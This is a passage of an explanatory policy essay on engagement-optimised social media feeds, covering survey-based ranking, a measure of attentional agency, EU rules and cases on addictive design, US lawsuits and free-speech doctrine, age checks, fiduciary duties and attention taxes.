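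An assistant with no financial interest can still go wrong if it learns only from behaviour, as the two-selves model showed for a browser plug-in. Compass partly avoids this because users tell it what they want. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that generative AI can also extract information from a web page without the advertisements. Users would benefit, but publishers and platforms would lose the revenue that pays for the page, so they have a strong reason to block such assistants or supply their own.

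### Ranking for satisfaction and return visits

Companies can also change what the feed is optimised for. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already asked users about individual posts in surveys, such as whether a post was worth their time. Only a small random sample of users sees each survey, so engineers train a model to predict how everyone else would answer and add its predictions to the ranking score.

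Those predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. A post predicted to be one standard deviation more satisfying than average would then be only about 0.2 standard deviations better. The gains are correspondingly modest. *USM* (2024) describes a survey model that TikTok adopted, which reduced dislikes by 2.6% and reports by 1.8%. In a 15-day Facebook test, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

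When a feed favours quality, people often spend less time on it at first, but the loss then fades. When YouTube showed fewer "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing several measures of quality from the ranking of some users' feeds. After a month, these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

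These cases suggest that a company can sometimes improve its feed without losing money if it waits long enough. They also show that the company still benefits in the long term when people use the feed more. If viewing on YouTube falls after a change but recovers within three months, the change has not solved the problem for someone who wants to spend less time there, although the time may be better spent.

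Long-term retention is a better guide than clicks to what users value, and it gives some support to ranked feeds. People on chronological feeds spent less time per day and returned less often, which suggests that ranking gives users something they value, though habit could produce the same pattern. Engineers also struggle to optimise for retention directly, because finding the best ranking weights would take many large experiments lasting months.

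Changes to ranking typically shift well-being or polarisation very little, by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A company that sincerely tried to rank for well-being could therefore be unable to tell which of two versions of its ranking was better.

### Measuring control over attention

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose measuring "attentional agency", the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions, in two parts. "Pull" is the value a feed gives the user as a fraction of the most it could give, based on what the company knows about that user's preferences. "Push" is the same fraction for someone who wants to be seen, such as an advertiser.

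Suppose a feed has two posts worth 10 and 6 to the user and an advertisement worth nothing, and the first three places have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. The best order for the user puts the advertisement last and is worth 10 + (6 × 0.63) = 13.8. If the company puts the advertisement first, the feed is worth (10 × 0.63) + (6 × 0.5) = 9.3. Pull is 9.3 ÷ 13.8, or 67%, while push is 100%. Moving the advertisement to last place would raise pull to 100% and cut push to 50%.

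An auditor could use this to find out how much of the user's attention a company is giving to advertisers, and whether some groups lose more than others. But companies mostly infer preferences from behaviour, and Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that what people attend to can differ sharply from what is good for them. A feed of nothing but celebrity gossip could score 100% for someone who wants to stop watching it but can't. Because the score depends on what the company knows, a company could also keep it high by never asking people what they want.

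Any of these measures could become another proxy to exploit. Workshop participants said that answers change with the wording of the question, and that "worth your time" is such a low standard that nearly everything meets it. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. A company under pressure could likewise look for a question that made its feed look good.

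Random surveys are harder for outsiders to manipulate than clicks, because nobody can choose to be asked. A company could also keep one measure out of the ranking system and use it only as a check. For example, if it ranked posts by predicted satisfaction, it could separately ask some users the next day whether they had stayed longer than they meant to. If predicted satisfaction kept rising while more users said yes, that would suggest the system had learned to raise the predicted score rather than users' actual satisfaction.

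## Laws and lawsuits over addictive design

A company that changes its feed to benefit its users may lose viewing time to rivals that don't. Harris therefore asked senators in 2019 for rules that would bind every company. By 2026, regulators, legislators and juries in Europe and the United States were acting on complaints like his. Most of the measures concern addictive design, meaning features said to encourage compulsive or excessive use. Clinicians disagree about whether social media can be addictive, but the measures generally don't depend on a diagnosis.

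| Measure | Stage reached | Premise of the asymmetry argument it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU cases against TikTok and Meta | Preliminary findings, February and July 2026 | People share limits on attention and self-control |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposal, September 2026 | The same limits, in children |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposal, November 2026 | Users can neither see what the system does nor match it |
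| Los Angeles verdict | $6 million, March 2026 | The system's objective departs from the user's interest |
| New Mexico verdict | $375 million, March 2026, followed by a court order | Users can't see what the system does |
| Meta's settlement with 47 states | $17 billion, August 2026 | The system's objective departs from the user's interest |
| California's SB 976 | Enacted in 2024, with court rulings in 2025 and August 2026 | Behavioural data reveal people's weaknesses |

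### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services with at least 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. It does not list forbidden features. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) quotes the Act's warning about interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions". In December 2023 the European Parliament named features that worried it, including endless scrolling, autoplay, personalised recommendations and "recapture notifications".

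On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Commission thought that rewarding people with a constant supply of new videos could put them into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

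On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. It was particularly concerned about children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* that Meta faces a fine of up to $12 billion if it doesn't disable autoplay and infinite scroll. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

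After a preliminary finding, the company can read the evidence, reply and offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision, which the company can then challenge in court. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding. By comparison, X changed the weights in its ranking system several times in 2026 alone. A law that requires companies to reduce risks can cover features nobody had thought of when the law was written, but it doesn't make enforcement any faster.

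### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

In autumn 2026 the Commission proposed two further laws. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, reports that the KIDS Act, published in September, would bar children under 13 from social media and require companies to keep their services safe for older children. The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that EU legislators had never before used the term "addictive design" in the binding articles of a legislative text.

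The Digital Fairness Act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that directive came from a market that "pre-dated the data and attention economy". The new rules would cover any business that targets consumers in the EU, so they would apply to a small puzzle game as well as Facebook.

Under the 2005 directive, a practice can be unfair if it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. The term suggests a purchase, but someone watching a free feed doesn't buy anything. Article 3(3) of the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a clarification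 of how authorities had come to read the old law.

This clarification lets a regulator treat lost time as a commercial matter even when nobody has lost money. If autoplay kept a viewer watching for ten more minutes, this could now count as a decision the company distorted. Ten more minutes gained through better recommendations would not count, so a regulator would need evidence beyond time spent. If the company had asked users whether they had meant to stay, its records of their answers could become the main evidence against it.

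Article 10 contains a general ban on online interfaces designed or run "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or in a way that otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. An annex lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Commission could add to the list without passing a new law. This part of the proposal best addresses the premise about different speeds, because a regulator could ban a new trick without years of negotiation.

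Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies told the Commission that existing law already dealt with these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. The DSA does prohibit manipulative interfaces in almost the same words. But that ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that already fall under consumer or data-protection law, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. Article 10 would close the gap.

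Article 17 requires companies to let adults switch off addictive features, which are those a company designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. A Chinese news report on the draft, *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and chatbots that simulate a relationship to keep people talking.

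A chatbot's warmth comes from its training, so it may have no separate feature to switch off. An off switch still seems feasible, since Kirk and colleagues raised and lowered a chatbot's warmth by changing a single number. For feeds, the examples are mostly interface features. If someone disabled all of those features, a learning system would still choose their posts unless they also picked the feed without profiling, which the DSA already requires the largest services to offer.

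A company that failed to provide the off switch would be acting unfairly by definition, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone's decisions had changed. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases. But the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not taken positions when the Commission published the proposal. The rules would apply only 12 months after they entered into force, so if negotiations took two years, people would get the switch in late 2029.

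### An off switch or a different default

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default for everyone. It rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use. The consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, instead promised "more choice and control for consumers", according to *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

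An off switch suits a population of users who differ widely, because people who are happy with how they use a service can leave everything as it is. It also requires less evidence to justify than a ban. If autoplay turned out to be harmless, companies would have done some unneeded engineering work, but viewers would have lost nothing. Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation called the proposal a "much-needed tool" for giving people back control over their time and money.

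Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital-rights groups, thinks it leaves too much work to users. She asks why the EU is willing to ban some manipulative designs outright but not addictive ones. She accepts that people enjoy engaging services, but argues that they don't necessarily want companies constantly testing how to keep them online for longer than they intended. EDRi had already called for fairness "by design and by default" in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026).

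She compares the off switch to cookie banners, which were meant to protect privacy but became hard to navigate. In her view, confusing controls would again frustrate people, companies would blame the EU, and politicians would propose weakening the law. The proposal has some protection against this. Its ban on repeated attempts to reverse a user's decision should stop an app from asking every week whether they want autoplay back. Article 29 also prohibits interface designs that undermine the new rules, but neither provision helps people who never look for the switch.

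Domínguez de Olazábal also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. This is weak evidence of what Europeans in general want, because it leaves out everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations usually care more about the subject than most.

The effect of defaults on behaviour is a better argument for her side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 viewers would rather not have autoplay, and only one person in 20 ever changes a setting they dislike. If autoplay is on by default, 38 people are left with a feature they don't want. If it is off, 57 go without one they would like. Leaving it on therefore gives fewer people the wrong setting. But a viewer without autoplay only has to tap the screen for the next episode, whereas a viewer with it may lose an evening.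 People also seem much more likely to restore a feature they miss than to turn off one they dislike. When Instagram hid like counts by default, about 65% of users brought them back, so probably far fewer than 57 people would go without autoplay for long.

This makes a strong case for turning off features that are easy to restore and that people often regret, such as autoplay. The case is weaker for notifications, since someone who doesn't get a message may never know what they missed. A third possibility is to make people choose when they first open the app, with neither option preselected. That would avoid guessing what they want, but they would have to decide before they knew how the feature affected them.

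She also asks whether a feature could be illegal under Article 10 even if the company provides the off switch that Article 17 requires. If not, companies could use the switch as a defence for manipulation. A DSA Observatory (2026) policy brief, published before the proposal, called for a blacklist that covered both addictive and deceptive practices. Parliament could still blacklist the worst features and keep the off-switch requirement for the rest.

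The Commission estimates that the whole act would prevent consumer losses of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of people's time. That is about 20 times its estimate of companies' continuing costs, which 张 reports as €678 million a year. But the act also covers subscriptions, video games and influencer marketing, so these totals don't show how much an off switch would achieve, or how much more a different default would.

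### American verdicts and settlements

In the United States, courts acted before Congress did. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google liable for psychological harm to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., and awarded her $6 million. She said the design of their services had hooked her as a child, and beauty filters and recommended posts had worsened her anxiety about her appearance. According to 张, her lawyers produced an internal Meta document from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on the service. Meta argued that her difficulties had other causes, including her home life.

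The award is tiny for companies of this size, but thousands of people have brought similar claims, and liability could change what a company optimises for. At the advertising rates used earlier, ten extra minutes a day earn about $9 per user in a year. If those minutes led one user in a million to win $6 million, the company would expect to pay $6 per user, and the extra time would still be profitable. If one user in 500,000 won, the expected cost would be $12 per user, and the extra time would lose money. Clay Calvert, a media-law specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, is quoted as saying that a series of such verdicts would force companies to rethink the design of their services.

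Lawsuits can only do this for severe harm. No lawyer would take the case of someone who just scrolls for longer each night than they meant to. Damages therefore encourage a company to protect its most vulnerable users, or to identify and exclude them, while it keeps everyone else scrolling for longer than they want.

In the New Mexico case, the state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its services were for children, including the risk of sexual exploitation. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties under a consumer-protection law. The state also asked a judge to order changes to the services, since a fine for past statements does not by itself change a product. The verdict is less useful as evidence about addictive design, but it helps address the problem behind one premise of the argument, that users can't see what a system does, because a company that could be fined for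 false assurances has a reason to disclose what its own researchers have found.

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly its average monthly revenue in 2025, to settle claims by 47 states. It also accepted terms on the design of its services. These terms could matter more than the money, since they apply to services that many millions of people use, and the states obtained them without having to win a dispute over scientific evidence or free speech. But the settlement binds only Meta. If its apps become easier to stop using and TikTok doesn't change, people may spend some of the time they save on TikTok.

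### Free speech and other people's posts

California's legislature tried to regulate all the companies in 2024 with SB 976. The law restricts "addictive feeds", defined as those that select or rank users' posts using information about the person viewing them. A company needs a parent's consent to give such a feed to a child. The law still allows search results and posts from accounts the child has chosen to follow. SB 976 is unusual because it restricts the use of behavioural data itself and doesn't restrict infinite scroll, so it comes closer than the other measures to regulating what distinguishes a feed that learns from its viewers from television.

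NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. On this view, a company that ranks posts is expressing a judgement, as a newspaper editor does when deciding what goes on the front page. The US Supreme Court largely accepted the comparison in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. But it did not decide whether the comparison holds for feeds that respond only to how users behave and apply no standards of their own.

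A federal appeals court took up that distinction in September 2025 and let most of SB 976 stand for the time being, reasoning that whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works. It blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default, which it considered a restriction on speech. Another ruling followed in August 2026.

Real feeds fall between the two cases. X's model learns relevance from engagement, which looks like a pure response to users' behaviour, but X also filters out violent posts and decides how much a reply counts compared with a like. X could call either choice editorial judgement. If a court protected every feed that involved some judgement, it would protect all real feeds, but it could instead protect only the judgement and allow legislators to restrict the behavioural part.

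A law requiring an off switch is much easier to defend. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders stop a company from sending them advertisements they found offensive, reasoning that nobody has a right to force a message on an unwilling recipient. A law that let adults turn off autoplay would also leave the decision to the recipient. The ruling on like counts suggests that a default set by the state would be harder to defend.

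The companies' other main defence is Section 230 of a 1996 law, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. They argue that nobody would keep scrolling through dull posts, so any harm from infinite scroll must come from the posts. K.G.M.'s lawyers avoided this defence by suing over the design of the services. The distinction between design and content has some basis, because the Netflix autoplay experiment found that the interface can change how long people spend watching the same programmes. But it is hard to maintain for recommendations, since a ranking algorithm affects people only through the posts it selects.

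A company's free speech defence can also weaken its Section 230 defence. In 2024 another federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a dangerous challenge after TikTok recommended a video of it. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are the company's own speech, Section 230 doesn't cover them, because it protects companies only from liability for other people's speech. A company can reply that Congress meant to protect this kind of editorial choice, and other courts have agreed. If all courts adopted the TikTok reasoning, a company that won on free speech would find it harder to avoid lawsuits over what it recommends.

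### Definitions, age checks and evidence of harm

Critics of the European proposal object to its central term, "addictive design". Patrick Grady calls it a "made-up category" in a statement by ITIF (2026), an American think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. He says the Commission has no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television.

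Grady is right that the words are vague. They could cover the cliffhangers that television writers use to make people watch the next episode, and requiring an off switch for those would be absurd. Legislators can avoid this by limiting the rules to interface features, as the published examples mostly do. A regulator could also use Allcott and colleagues' proposed test, which counts a feature as addictive only if people would reject it in advance but use it in the moment. That test would be much more precise than the word "excessive".

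Rules for children raise a different problem, because a company can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are children, and its age check is right 95% of the time for both children and adults. It would classify 5,000 children as adults and 45,000 adults as children, so nearly a third of the users it treated as children would be adults. Losing autoplay would do those adults little harm, but being excluded would do them a lot, and proving their age might mean handing over an identity document. France's parliament passed a ban on social media for under-15s in July 2026, but 张 reports that the Constitutional Council stopped it over free expression, privacy and the method of checking ages.

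Another argument for EDRi's position is that a default that applied to everyone would need no age checks, although EDRi's critics would say that such a default treats adults like children. The Digital Fairness Act leaves the matter to the KIDS Act, and its own rules on advertising and prices for minors do not require companies to collect more data to find out who is a child.

The amount of evidence of harm a legislature needs to regulate feeds depends partly on whether judges treat the law as a restriction on speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, partly because the studies showed only correlations. Most of the research on short video and attention would also fall short if judges applied the same standard to a feed law. A legislature could act on much weaker evidence if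 they treated the law as an ordinary product rule.

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' conduct probably contributed substantially to one woman's illness, not whether feeds make young people ill on average, so its verdict doesn't fill the gap. The verdict could be right even if the average effect is close to zero, and evidence of average harm wouldn't show what made her ill. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the effects of different policies and the gaps and disputes in the evidence.

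Grady treats the lack of clinical evidence as a reason not to act at all. Requiring clinical evidence is reasonable for a ban that would take a popular service away from adults, but too strict for an off switch, which can be justified by the much better evidence that many people use these services more than they want to. The standard for a default should be somewhere in between, and companies could test a default for a year in a few countries before the EU decided whether to require it everywhere.

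### Duties, taxes and limits

Rules about particular features have a weakness, because a company forbidden to use one can invent another. Some legal scholars would instead regulate the relationship between a company and its users. Jack Balkin of Yale has argued that companies holding a lot of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty like those of a doctor or lawyer. Harris made a similar proposal to the Senate. Such duties directly address the premise that the system's objective differs from the user's interest.

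A lawyer who bills by the hour earns more from a long case but has a duty not to drag it out. An ad-funded feed also earns more from a long visit. If a company's test showed that a change raised viewing by 2% but also increased the share of people who stayed longer than they meant to, a duty of loyalty would require the company to drop the change. The duty would cover a new feature as soon as it launched, without anyone having to add it to a list.

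Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors of such companies already owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the practices that a duty to users would forbid. They doubted that a company could be loyal to people while selling access to their attention. A statute could put users first, but courts would then have to decide what loyalty requires when what a person does on impulse conflicts with what they want on reflection. A company could avoid collecting evidence by never asking people whether they had meant to stay. The duty would therefore need to require companies to measure this, and outsiders would need access to the results.

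The legal scholar John Newman goes further in *Attention Capitalism* (2026), which considers limits and taxes on attention. The effect of a tax depends heavily on its design. In 2024, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. This would not give an ad-funded company a reason to rank posts differently, because it would still keep more money by earning more from ads. But the tax could lead the company to switch to subscriptions. If a user would bring in $60 a year through advertising or $45 through subscriptions, an untaxed company would choose advertising, but the tax would reduce the $60 to $30 and make subscriptions more profitable.

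A tax on time would change the ranking directly. In the earlier example, ten minutes of viewing earned the company 2.5 cents. If the government charged 3 cents for every ten minutes of a visit beyond the first 30, the company would lose half a cent by keeping a viewer for 40 minutes instead of 30, and its engineers would have a reason to help people stop. The tax would work whatever new feature the company invented, so it also addresses the premise about different speeds. But it would penalise a welcome extra ten minutes as much as a regretted one, which makes it a poor fit for a chatbot that helps a student revise through a long evening. Someone would also have to record how long each person spent on each service.

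A legal limit on hours has the same fault and is harder to enforce. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. In a 2023 paper, David Zendle and colleagues examined billions of hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy play had fallen after the restriction. Their data did not separate children from adults and covered only part of the industry, so they could have missed a real effect on children. Still, a child who reaches the limit in one game can borrow a parent's account or open another app. Adults would have even more ways around a limit and a better claim to be left alone.
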